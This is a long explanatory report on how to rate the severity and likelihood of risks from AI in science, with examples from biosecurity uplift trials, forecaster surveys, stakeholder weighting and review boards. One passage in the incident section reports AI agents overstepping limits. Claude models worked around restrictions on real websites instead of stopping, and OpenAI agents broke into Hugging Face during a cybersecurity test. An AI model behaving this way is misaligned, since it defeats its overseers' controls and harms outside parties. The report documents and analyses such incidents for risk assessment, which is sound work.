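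The older definition may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI thought the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI was still using the framework on 1 September, when *Path to Astra* announced that the company's Astra model had reached the "Critical" capability threshold for cybersecurity, which triggers stricter safeguards.

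The European Union's AI Act instead defines systemic risk by a model's reach and its effects on matters such as health, safety and fundamental rights, in a passage quoted by Emergo by UL, a consultancy for medical device makers. The definition sets no threshold in deaths or dollars. Companies that sign the Code write their own criteria for acceptable risk and explain them to the EU's AI Office. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the Code's risk management process far more demanding than current industry practice. But a company could still set lenient criteria, so the AI Office has to judge the criteria as well as the results.

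The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the Code's chairs warn that hundreds of models may pass this threshold within a few years, although they drafted the rules for about 5 to 15 companies. Computing power is also a poor guide to severity in science, because a small, specialised toxicity predictor falls outside the Code however much harm it could do.

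Numerical definitions can exclude slow or scattered harms. Suppose a toxicity predictor wrongly clears a food additive, which then kills ten people a year in each of twenty countries. The deaths would pass 50 within four months, but a lawyer could argue that no single incident caused them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the harm from a closely tracked risk to be "instantaneous or irremediable", so a slow, reversible harm might not qualify.

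The choice of categories matters as much as the numbers. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's April 2025 update stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, and that the company planned to address them through its terms of service and by monitoring use of its models. A year later, OpenAI included harmful manipulation in its document for regulators, though it described its approach as exploratory.

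### A few deaths or a million rashes

Multiplying separate ratings for severity and scope can give very different harms the same score. Suppose a team rates both from 1 to 5, where a scope of 1 means fewer than 100 people are affected and 5 means at least 100,000 are. An explosion that kills three technicians rates 5 for severity and 1 for scope. A badly designed skin cream that gives three million people a mild rash for a day rates 1 for severity and 5 for scope. Both harms get a combined score of 5, so the scores give the team no reason to prevent the explosion first.

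Most people would object to that tie. One remedy is to include scope in the severity rating, as the Australian consequence descriptions do. The designers could then put "any death" in the top category, which would rank the explosion above the rash. But a single rating wouldn't show whether a high score came from one terrible injury or a million small ones, which need different mitigations, such as a blast screen to protect three technicians or a product recall to protect millions of customers.

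Another remedy is to count the people and weight the harm to each. Health economists do something similar when they estimate lost years of healthy life. If each technician would have lived another 40 years, the explosion causes a loss of 120 years. Suppose a day with a mild rash is 1% worse than a day in full health. Three million such days are then equivalent to about 82 lost years, so the explosion is worse. If the team instead uses 2%, the rash is equivalent to about 164 lost years and is worse than the explosion.

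The calculation is therefore sensitive to a weight that nobody can measure precisely. It also raises a moral question, since some people think that no number of rashes could outweigh a death. But it has the advantage of accounting for how long a harm lasts, which the five-point scale does not. If the rash lasted an hour instead of a day, its total harm at a weight of 1% would fall to about three and a half years. The explosion would then clearly be worse, even though the five-point scale would still rate the two equally.

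Counting people also helps distinguish among the largest harms. The top scope level in this example covers everything from a city of 100,000 to the whole world, so a local water contamination and a pandemic get the same scope score. For most laboratories, the best approach is probably to rate severity and scope separately, without multiplying them, and to record an estimated number of people beside the scope rating. Reversibility should have its own entry because neither rating captures it.

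### False findings and published hazards

False findings are hard to place on any of these scales because their scope grows. Suppose an AI system invents a result that three studies rely on within two years, and each of those studies leads to three more in the next two years, and so on. The error will have spread to 12 studies after four years and 39 after six. Severity may stay low, with each research group wasting perhaps a few months, until a hospital bases a treatment on the result.

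The damage also becomes harder to undo. A journal can retract a paper within weeks, but a retraction does not give researchers back their time or repair harm to patients. Correcting a new false finding is urgent under the test in Principle 24, even if the finding has not hurt anyone yet. A team that rates scope on the day of publication will underestimate it. The team should instead estimate how far the error will have spread by the time someone is likely to notice it, so the scope rating has to account for detectability.

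Hazardous knowledge raises a different problem, because publishing a method that could help someone cause mass harm injures nobody by itself, but the opportunity it creates cannot be undone. Even if the journal withdraws the article, other people will have copies. The same applies to a model that anyone can download, but a company can cut off access to a model it keeps on its own computers.

Definitions of irreversible harm do not always cover the publication of a dangerous method. The Preparedness Framework criterion covers harm that people feel immediately or that becomes inevitable. Publication may lead to neither, since someone still has to use the method. A team could conclude that publishing is harmless and that a later attack is someone else's responsibility. It would be safer to rate both the severity of the worst plausible misuse and whether anyone can reverse the decision to publish.

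Treating these separately also shows the value of waiting. A group can publish a withheld method later but can't take back a published one, so a short delay makes sense if evidence about the danger is likely to arrive soon. Delay also causes harm, especially if vaccine researchers need the same method, and that harm can be irreversible too if patients die in the meantime.

### Ranking by severity alone

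Teams often have decent evidence about how severe a misuse would be but almost none about how likely it is. The weedkiller laboratory was in this position when it assessed the risk that its toxicity predictor would be stolen.

One response is to leave likelihood out and start with the gravest harms. Principle 24 does this for human rights. The EU Code is more cautious, but Samwald and colleagues give an important role to the precautionary principle when scientific data are too poor for a complete assessment. A made-up probability can lower a grave risk's ranking and make the decision look scientific. Irreversible harms also leave no chance to learn from the first mistake, and money can't compensate people who have died.

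The objection to rating risks by severity alone is that people can imagine a catastrophe for almost any tool. A literature search could help someone find a dangerous paper, and a statistics package could help them analyse an experiment. Both tools would then rate as high as a model that designs pathogens, and the team would have no way to choose between them. Harms that happen every year, such as faulty dose calculations, would rank at the bottom. The International Science Council warns that many claims for and against AI are hyperbolic and recommends calibrated, more detailed evaluation.

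The human rights rule was written for businesses, whose harms are often already happening or easy to foresee, such as unsafe factory conditions. Ranking these harms by severity works reasonably well because few of them are speculative. The United Nations also expects companies to address every impact eventually, so the ranking only decides the order, whereas a laboratory with a small safety budget may never get past the first risk on its list.

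Screening out far-fetched scenarios before ranking would answer much of the objection. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes two useful tests: there must be a causal pathway from the AI capability to the harm, and the outcome must be one people could not achieve with earlier tools, such as those available in 2021. The literature search and the statistics package would probably fail the second test. A third requirement, that the company can measure the capability, is riskier because a danger may be real before anyone has a test for it. OpenAI places some such dangers in a separate research category instead of dropping them.

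A team can also calculate how likely a catastrophe would have to be to deserve priority. Suppose faulty predictions kill about 20 people a year, while a possible misuse would kill 10,000. If the mitigations cost the same and work equally well, the misuse should come first when its yearly chance is above 20 ÷ 10,000, or one in 500. The team then only has to judge whether the chance is above that, which is easier than estimating it exactly. If experts' estimates range from one in 50 to one in 50,000, the calculation won't show which risk should come first, and the team must decide how much to spend on protection against the worst case.

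## Rating likelihood when harm may be deliberate

To compare a possible misuse with a threshold such as one in 500, a team still needs some idea of how likely the misuse is. For accidents, it can often start from a base rate, which is the number of times something has gone wrong divided by the number of times it could have. The weedkiller laboratory had one, because past tests showed how often its predictor passed a harmful compound. Teams seldom have such a record for deliberate misuse. Misuse requires someone who wants to cause harm, has the skill and access to do it, and isn't stopped in time. Any of these conditions can change after the team records its rating.

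### Attackers respond to defences

Unlike an accident, a person who intends harm may respond to a safeguard by trying another method. Suppose an intruder has a 20% chance of getting into a laboratory's systems with a stolen password and a 15% chance of getting in by bribing an employee. The laboratory adds a second login check, which cuts the chance of success with a stolen password to 2%. An intruder who knows about the check will turn to bribery, so the risk falls only from 20% to 15%. A team that treated intruders like equipment failures would wrongly report a tenfold drop.

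Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, object to applying probabilistic risk assessment, an engineering method, to terrorism. The method assigns a probability to each event in a sequence, which suits equipment such as valves and pumps. But terrorists research their options before choosing one, and they may know things that the analysts don't. In that case, Brown and Cox argue, asking intelligence analysts for attack probabilities can be "worse than useless".

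Rios and Rios Insua summarise work by other risk analysts who defend event trees, which are branching diagrams of what could happen at each stage. The objection is strongest when a team uses fixed attack probabilities to choose between defences, as in the login example, and weaker when the team only wants to know whether a risk is closer to one in ten or one in ten thousand. Adding detail doesn't solve the problem. The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) criticised an American government assessment for using models far more detailed than the data could support.

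### Stand-ins for likelihood

Nobody can count future attackers, so frameworks rate things that are easier to observe. Four stand-ins are common:

| Stand-in | What it helps a team estimate | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Availability of the model | How many people could use it | Whether any of them mean harm |
| Skill required | How many of those people could succeed | Whether they could recruit a specialist |
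| Uplift | How much AI raises their chance of success | How many people would try |
| Detectability | How likely someone is to notice and step in | Whether the attacker cares about getting caught |

Some frameworks score these directly, as RAND does with its actor capability score for AI-enabled biological tools. None of the four measures intent, and neither do He and colleagues' seven dimensions.

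Reporting uplift only as a ratio can be misleading. Suppose AI raises novices' chance of completing a difficult task from 0.1% to 0.5%, and specialists' chance from 20% to 40%. The uplift is fivefold for novices and twofold for specialists. But AI adds four people who can do the task per 1,000 novices, and 200 per 1,000 specialists. It would add more capable novices than capable specialists only if novices outnumbered specialists by more than 50 to one. A team should therefore record the percentages with and without AI for each group, and the group's size.

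### Multiplying the steps

A more explicit method is to list the steps that must all succeed for the harm to happen, and multiply their chances. Suppose a misuse has five steps, and each figure is the chance of completing that step for someone who has completed the earlier ones:

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.001

One attempt in 1,000 succeeds. If AI doubles the second figure from 0.1 to 0.2, the success rate doubles to 2 in 1,000. That would still count as "rare" in many matrices, including the Australian one, where the ceiling for "rare" is 5%.

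In this calculation, even an AI system that made the second step certain would raise the overall probability of success only to 0.01, because the other four steps would still stop most attempts. AI that helps with several steps is more worrying, because doubling the probabilities of the second, third and fifth steps would make success eight times as likely.

These are chances per attempt, but a matrix uses the chance over a period. If 50 people a year made independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9%. If AI doubled the probability of the second step, it would be about 9.5%. That moves the risk from "rare" to "unlikely" and, for a severe harm, from medium to high. Whether the same uplift changes the rating therefore depends on how many people try.

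Each step's figure should cover only people who completed the earlier steps, and it is easy to use a figure for a wider group by mistake. Perhaps one person in five can do the third step, but four in five of those who managed the second step can do it, because both need the same skill. The correct figure is then 0.8, not 0.2, and the total is 0.004. Errors also compound, so if each of the original five figures could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the true total could be anywhere from about 0.00003 to 0.032.

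### What tests of a model can contribute

Safety benchmarks measure one early step, whether a model gives a harmful answer when asked. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models on 94 kinds of risk, including risks from AI in science, using ordinary prompts and five methods of tricking models into ignoring their safeguards. Nearly all the models did well on long-studied problems such as hate speech and privacy, but the risks were much higher in science, where even standard questions could sometimes draw out restricted expertise.

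A laboratory choosing between two models could use such results to pick the one that helps a malicious user less. It could also use the share of harmful prompts that succeed as a rough value for one step in the chain. But the testers choose the prompts, so that share doesn't measure how often real users would get a harmful answer. A determined user can also keep trying. If each request had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 20 requests would be 64%.

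Tong and colleagues also rank 18 of the models by relative safety. A rank is even less useful for rating likelihood, since the safest model on a list may still be dangerous.

Tests of knowledge also cover only an early step. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology experiments, according to *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a blog summary of the International AI Safety Report. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that language models enabled people with limited training in bioscience to perform at or above expert level on computer-based tasks. This does not establish whether they could do the same at a laboratory bench.

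### A trial in a real laboratory

Early research on AI and biological attacks mostly covered only information and planning. RAND's 2024 study, for instance, asked 45 people to plan an attack, some with the internet alone and others with a language model as well. The plans made with a model did not score significantly higher. Models have improved so much since then that this result is now mainly of historical interest.

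Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, made a more lasting objection to this research. Gathering information is usually only an early stage of an attack, which also requires materials, equipment and practical skill. Peppin and colleagues knew of no study that had tested how help with information affected the later stages, and concluded that an attack might remain unlikely even if AI made the information much easier to get.

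Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested some of those later stages. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and their safety classifiers, which normally block dangerous answers, were turned off. The participants worked without instruction in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The three core tasks, which modelled part of the process of making a virus, were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had made them.

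| Result | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The models included o3, which beat most experts on written questions about laboratory problems, yet they did not measurably help novices finish the work. Participants struggled to get accurate answers about DNA assembly, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

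The trial does not rule out uplift from AI. Only nine people completed the core tasks, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a cut in success of about three quarters to a 2.6-fold increase. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

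Other results suggest a modest benefit. People with language models got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. After seeing how few people had finished, the team added a statistical model that pooled all the tasks. They used it to estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. If that applied to the second step in the five-step example, the total would rise from 0.001 to 0.0014, with a range of about 0.0007 to 0.0026.

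The trial could overstate or understate a real attacker's chances. Participants had a working laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to arrange. But they could work for only four hours a day and couldn't ask anyone for help, and 40% of those with language models never uploaded an image for analysis. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst case. The models are also out of date. At a roundtable covered in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), one participant complained that research shaping policy in 2025 had used models from 2022. This trial had a much shorter lag, but anyone who uses it to rate a model released in late 2026 is relying on evidence from much weaker models.

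### From laboratory skill to the chance of an attack

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report from the AI governance research group GovAI, estimates the yearly chance that an individual or a group of up to five people deliberately causes an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. It compares today's risk with a scenario in which AI passes two capability thresholds. The first is enabling an extra 10% of science graduates to make a known virus in a laboratory, and the second is helping them write attack plans that a panel of experts would judge satisfactory.

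The model treats people with different training separately. Where AI changes an estimate, the table shows the figure before and after:

| Estimate | Biology PhDs with laboratory experience | Science graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could do the laboratory work | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Could overcome the other practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
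| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

(Some of Righetti's tables label the third row as the share who would be caught, but the calculation uses it as the share who would succeed.)

The annual risk of an epidemic is about 0.16% before AI and 1.1% after, if we multiply down each column, add the results and assume a 20% chance that a release becomes an epidemic. Righetti reports 0.15% and 1.0%, from simulations that also account for the uncertainty in each figure. The number of capable people rises elevenfold, but the risk rises only about sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that he considers less likely to try.

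Intent has a large effect on the result. Righetti assumes that science graduates and other people would be twice as likely to try if AI improved their chances of success. Without that assumption, the same multiplication gives about 0.7% instead of 1.1%. The assumption is reasonable because an easier plan may attract more people, but no trial has tested it.

The figure for intent also has the weakest evidence. Righetti reports that past attempts at chemical, biological and similar attacks suggest about 0.01 attempts per million science graduates a year, while comparisons with other rare violence suggest about 0.1. Some forecasters he surveyed went as high as 100, which he considers unreasonable. Public records miss plots that failed or stayed secret. For one well-known poison, American records imply about one case every three years, but some specialists told him that more than ten people a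 year intended to use it.

The final 90% intervals are therefore wide, at 0.02% to 1.4% a year before AI and 0.15% to 13% after, and they overlap. Six subject experts and five "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, reviewed the model and gave similar median estimates of 0.1% and 0.6%. They had first read a draft of his reasoning, which may have pulled their answers towards his.

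When Righetti plots the results on the matrix in the British government's National Risk Register, the AI scenario moves the risk into a more concerning category. On the Australian scale, 0.15% and 1% are both "rare", so a sevenfold increase would leave the rating at medium. The top of his range, 13%, would count as "unlikely" and raise the rating to high. A 1% yearly chance would also pass the 5% boundary if the team measured it over six years instead of one.

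The trial and this model partly answer Peppin and colleagues' objection. The trial measured some laboratory steps under controlled conditions, and the model gives an explicit estimate for the whole chain. But the estimates of intent, practical obstacles and spread still depend on historical comparisons and expert judgement rather than experimental evidence, and no ethical experiment could test the full sequence.

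### Asking forecasters

Another approach is to ask experts for the overall probability and let them weigh the steps themselves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% assuming AI could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

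Most participants expected that to take until after 2030, but o3 had done it by April 2025. Taken literally, their forecasts implied that the risk was now 1.5%. Yet when the institute put a similar question to 77 forecasters later that year, the median was again 0.3%, as Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The two groups of forecasters were different, so the comparison isn't exact. One explanation is that the first group imagined a model that could do much more than pass the test. A team should be wary of automatically raising a likelihood rating when a model passes a test named in a forecast.

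The second survey also checked the forecasters against reality, by asking them to predict the laboratory trial:

| Median prediction for completing the core tasks | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work but made the worst predictions. This was only one trial with small groups, but it is a reason not to leave likelihood ratings to subject experts alone.

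Learning the results had little effect on most forecasts of an outbreak. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When Parry and colleagues asked about a hypothetical repeat in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median rose to 0.7%. The forecasters expected a fivefold uplift in the laboratory to roughly double the overall risk, which makes sense if other steps and more skilled people account for much of that risk. Parry and colleagues' definition of a human-caused outbreak also included laboratory accidents.

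Defences affect the forecasts as much as capabilities do. In the first survey, the median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a known virus. The figure fell to 0.4% if AI models also had stronger safeguards and companies that make synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders. Raters should therefore state which safeguards they assume, because a later reader may otherwise think the risk is low even without them.

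These sources are less independent than they may appear. Righetti is an author of both the laboratory trial and the paper on the first survey, Williams, Righetti and colleagues' *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), and he used that survey's answers in his model. Agreement between these sources is therefore weaker support than agreement between separate research teams.

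### Counting accidents

Accidents should be easier to rate, since they don't depend on anyone's intentions, but laboratories don't always report them. *Cyber-biological convergence*, a review of security risks in the life sciences, cites a biosecurity consultancy that said incidents and exposures in the highest-security laboratories go unreported. An accident rate estimated from public reports could therefore be far too low.

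A public record of AI agents misbehaving began to form in 2026. OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The same month, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. These cases show that such failures happen outside laboratory demonstrations, and they give teams realistic scenarios to rate.

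These cases don't show how often the failures happen, because calculating a rate also requires the total number of agent runs. If OpenAI's 19 cases came from 19,000 runs, the rate would be one in 1,000, but if they came from 19 million, it would be one in a million. An increase in cases from one year to the next could mean that agents had become less reliable, that people were using them more, or that companies had become better at finding problems.

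The numerator, the number of incidents, is uncertain too. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, which could count as one incident or 700. Companies also can't disclose incidents they haven't noticed, and some take months to come to light.

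A laboratory that uses agents to run equipment can build a better record of its own by logging every run, including the uneventful ones, along with the agent's version, the equipment it controlled, and any error that someone caught before it did harm. After n independent runs without an incident, the 95% upper limit on the incident rate is roughly 3 ÷ n, so 300 uneventful runs rule out only rates above about 1%. At 1,000 runs a year, a 1% rate would mean about ten incidents.

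## Stakeholders: who is affected and who does the rating

Ratings of severity and likelihood also depend on who gives them. A company that sells a toxicity predictor and a family living beside a trial field could rate the same risk differently, even with the same evidence. Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Harmonics* that existing frameworks mostly take the view of the companies that build or use AI and overlook the people it harms.

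### Three roles

A risk assessment involves people who may be harmed, people who can reduce the risk, and people who assign the ratings. In the weedkiller programme, the trial workers may be harmed, the laboratory's managers can pay for better tests, and the project team fills in the matrix. These roles can overlap. The chemists on the team rate the risk and can also reduce it, but they are seldom in the field when a harmful compound gets through. The stakeholder dimension proposed by He and colleagues covers only people who may be harmed, so a team that uses it needs to list the people in the other two roles separately.

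Suppose a hospital research group trains a model on patient records to propose new drugs, and a robotic laboratory makes and tests them overnight. A team that starts from kinds of harm might write down privacy, accuracy and safety, and give each a single rating. A team that starts from the people affected would produce something more like this illustrative list:

| Group | What could go wrong for them | Who can reduce the risk | Can they rate it themselves? |
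|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | They spend years building on a false result | The group's statisticians | Yes |
| Patients and data subjects | The model reveals details from their records | The hospital's data office | Yes, if someone asks them |
| Laboratory staff | The robot leaves a hazardous mixture for the morning shift | The safety officer and the robot's supplier | Yes |
| Companies | A partner spends millions on a drug that fails | The partner's own reviewers | Yes, and they have staff to do it |
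| The public | Someone uses the model to look for poisons | Whoever controls access to the model | Only through a survey or representatives |
| Ecosystems | Solvent waste reaches a river | The waste contractor and the regulator | No |
| Future users of the findings | A doctor relies on an error that nobody corrected | Journals and database curators | No |

The longer list separates harms that a single rating would hide. Under "accuracy", for example, a false result wastes the researchers' time, but it could damage a future patient's health. The team can also use the list to see whom to contact, because the people who can reduce a risk are often not the ones it would harm. Someone else has to rate the harm to the river and to future doctors. An ecologist could rate the harm to the river and an experienced clinician the harm to future doctors, and the record should show that they were rating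 on behalf of others.

### Two ways to rank the same ratings

Once each group has its own rating, the team needs a rule for turning several ratings into one order of priority. Suppose researchers, companies and the public each rate two risks from 1 to 5 for the harm they would suffer themselves:

| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 2 | 4 |
| Companies | 2 | 4 |
| The public | 5 | 3 |
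| Sum | 9 | 11 |
| Highest rating | 5 | 4 |

The team would rank Risk B first if it added up the ratings, but Risk A first if it went by the group that would be worst off.

Adding up the ratings treats a point of harm as equally important whoever suffers it, which is a rough form of utilitarianism. A team that ignored losses to researchers and companies could leave more harm in total. But those groups chose to use the technology and expect to gain from it, while the public may have had no say. Adding up the ratings lets moderate losses to others outweigh grave harm to the public.

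Ranking risks by how they affect the worst-off group puts that grave harm first. The rule resembles the philosopher John Rawls's argument that a society should judge its basic institutions by how they treat its worst-off members. Under HUDERIA, teams consider who would suffer most, which is a step in the same direction. The rule's weakness is that it ignores everyone else, so a risk rated 5, 1 and 1 would outrank one rated 4, 4 and 4.

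A compromise is to add up the ratings but give some groups more weight. If the public's rating counts *w* times as much as each of the others, risk A scores 4 + 5*w* and risk B scores 8 + 3*w*. Risk A comes first when *w* is greater than 2. The team would then have to explain why harm to the public matters more than twice as much as the same harm to a company.

One possible reason is that the public is larger. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 people affected are researchers or company staff, and the rest are the public. The average rating per person is then 4.97 for risk A and 3.01 for risk B, so counting people instead of groups reverses the result of the simple sum. This calculation is valid only if the ratings measure harm to each person. If the public chose 5 partly because so many people would be affected, it counts the number of people twice.

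The comparison between the two risks also depends on how a team divides people into groups, even when the harm to each person stays the same. If the team merges researchers and companies into one group of professionals, the two risks tie at 7. If it splits companies into drug firms and software firms that give the same ratings, risk B's lead grows from two points to four. The team should therefore settle the list of groups and any weights before it sees the ratings.

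A framework also has to specify what the groups are rating. The worst-off rule, which takes the highest rating, makes sense if each group rates the harm to itself. If each group instead rates the harm to society as a whole, a 2 from researchers and a 5 from the public are conflicting estimates of the same harm, and taking the highest lets the most worried group decide.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

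Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review requires researchers to identify the risks of their own projects and then has outsiders check their assessment. Institutional review boards at American universities protect the people who take part in a study. Under federal rules, these boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces. A project that trains a model on public chemical data has no participants, so it may get no review.

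*ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the first year of the review process. Researchers applying to a large AI funding programme at Stanford wrote a short statement of the risks to society, to groups within it and to the wider world, and of how they would reduce them. Once the programme had chosen the proposals it wanted to fund, at least two academics from different fields read each one and scored their level of concern from 1 to 5. The panel's chairs used the scores, which applicants never saw, to decide which proposals needed discussion. Applicants received written comments, and some had to reply before the programme released their money. The panel could recommend against funding, but the programme made the final decision.

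Early on, some applicants named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely. The Review responded by requiring them to say what they would do about each risk. Applicants who want a grant have a reason to rate their own project's risks as unlikely, and this rule makes such a rating less useful to them.

The Review handled 41 proposals that year. All six large projects and ten of the 35 small ones had to respond to the panel's comments, and the panel eventually supported every proposal. Panellists found new risks in 26 of the 35 small projects. Applicants most often mentioned unrepresentative data or participants, while panellists most often raised harm to particular groups, which they did for 11 projects, compared with seven for applicants. This supports having someone outside the team look for stakeholders.

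The effect on the research is less certain. Of the 23 project leaders who answered a survey, all were willing to go through the process again, and 58% said it had influenced their design. In interviews with 16 researchers, only four could point to a specific change, though one had altered the project's main research question to focus on privacy. Six more expected the process to shape their work later. There was no comparison group, and neither the survey nor the interviews measured whether the projects went on to cause less harm.

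The Review is also better at finding risks than at ranking them. One medical researcher told interviewers that the hard part was working out "how important a particular ethical concern is", and that the Review hadn't helped with that.

By November 2024, the Review had covered more than 160 proposals, according to Stanford HAI (2024), a submission to the US National Science Foundation from scholars at the Review and Stanford's AI institute. Bias came up in 80% of the institute's projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and worsening inequality in 60%. These percentages measure only frequency, so a risk that rarely came up could still be the most severe.

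One case in the submission resembles the weedkiller example. Researchers planned an algorithm to predict the toxicity of new chemicals and realised, with help from the examples in the Review's form, that someone could use it to find toxic ones. They promised to publicise its proper uses and monitor how people used it. The panel wanted stronger measures because the tool would attract malicious users. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and came back for more help. The Review then began work on a framework for reducing the misuse of AI in biomedicine. A single rating of "high" would have prompted these steps much less effectively than a conversation with people who could withhold funding.

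Other funders take some of the same steps. Under the European Union's Horizon 2020 programme, for example, applicants filled in an ethics checklist and independent experts screened many of the proposals (*Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020 grant proposals*). But *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out that funders' criteria tend to stress public benefit, which gives applicants little reason to mention possible harm.

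Conferences review ethics much later, when researchers submit finished papers. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, rejected one paper on ethical grounds in 2021 and conditionally accepted several others, according to *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026). Review at that stage can influence what gets published, but it is often too late to change the work. Even at Stanford, one researcher couldn't act on the panel's advice about data collection because the data had already been collected.

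### An international standard for impact assessment

An organisation without a review panel could use the international standard ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology* (May 2025), which gives guidance on assessing how an AI system could affect individuals and societies. It is meant for organisations of any size that develop, provide or use AI, and covers when to carry out an assessment, how to document it and how to fit it into existing risk management.

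The final draft from ISO/IEC has separate headings for people who are directly affected and for other interested parties. In the hospital example, patients whose records trained the model would come under the first heading, and a regulator could come under the second. Other headings cover benefits, harms, system failures, and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The misuse heading would help with the case of the chemist who designs toxic molecules on an office computer, which could be rated low risk on the STFC form.

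The main difference from Stanford's process is that under ISO/IEC 42005, the organisation assesses its own system. It can consult the people affected, but its staff write the assessment, and they may have a deadline to meet. A laboratory could combine the two by using the standard's headings for its own assessment and then sending the result to a reviewer from outside the project.

### Building severity rankings from incidents

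Vei and colleagues try to reduce the organisation's influence by starting from harm that has already happened. Their framework, AI Harmonics, uses the AIAAIC Repository, a public collection of AI incidents in which human annotators have labelled the harms. The framework needs only an ordinal scale of severity.

The framework then measures how concentrated each type of harm is across the severity levels, with a variation on the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. Political and physical harms were the most concentrated, and Vei and colleagues conclude that these need the most urgent mitigation. The ranking stayed stable when they changed the order of the severity levels or added errors to the labels.

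They also compare their measure with the Criticality Index, an older cybersecurity measure based on average ranks. The two agree closely, but this is weak support because, as Vei and colleagues explain, each is a linear transformation of the other when both use the same ordinal data. They would therefore agree even if both were inaccurate.

For AI in science, the bigger limitation is the data. The collection will miss catastrophes that haven't happened yet and harms that nobody notices, such as those that result when a toxicity predictor wrongly labels a compound safe. The annotators are also outsiders, who may rate an injury they read about differently from the person who was injured. The method is therefore more useful for ranking common harms than for deciding how much attention to give a rare disaster.

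### What 272 experts thought

Experts can also rate harms that have never happened. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey led by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The researchers asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks from AI in general, not only from its use in science. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. The survey ran from September to November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three rounds.

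The experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each one, they divided 100 points among five severity levels, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each level of harm was over the next five years. This let them express uncertainty that a single rating would hide. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains how the answers become an average. The team numbers the levels from 1 to 5, multiplies each number by the share of points it received, and adds the results. For an expert who gave the five levels 10, 20, 30, 25 and 15 points, the sum would be:

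0.1 + 0.4 + 0.9 + 1.0 + 0.75 = 3.15

These five risks had the highest averages:

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities in AI systems | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
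| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

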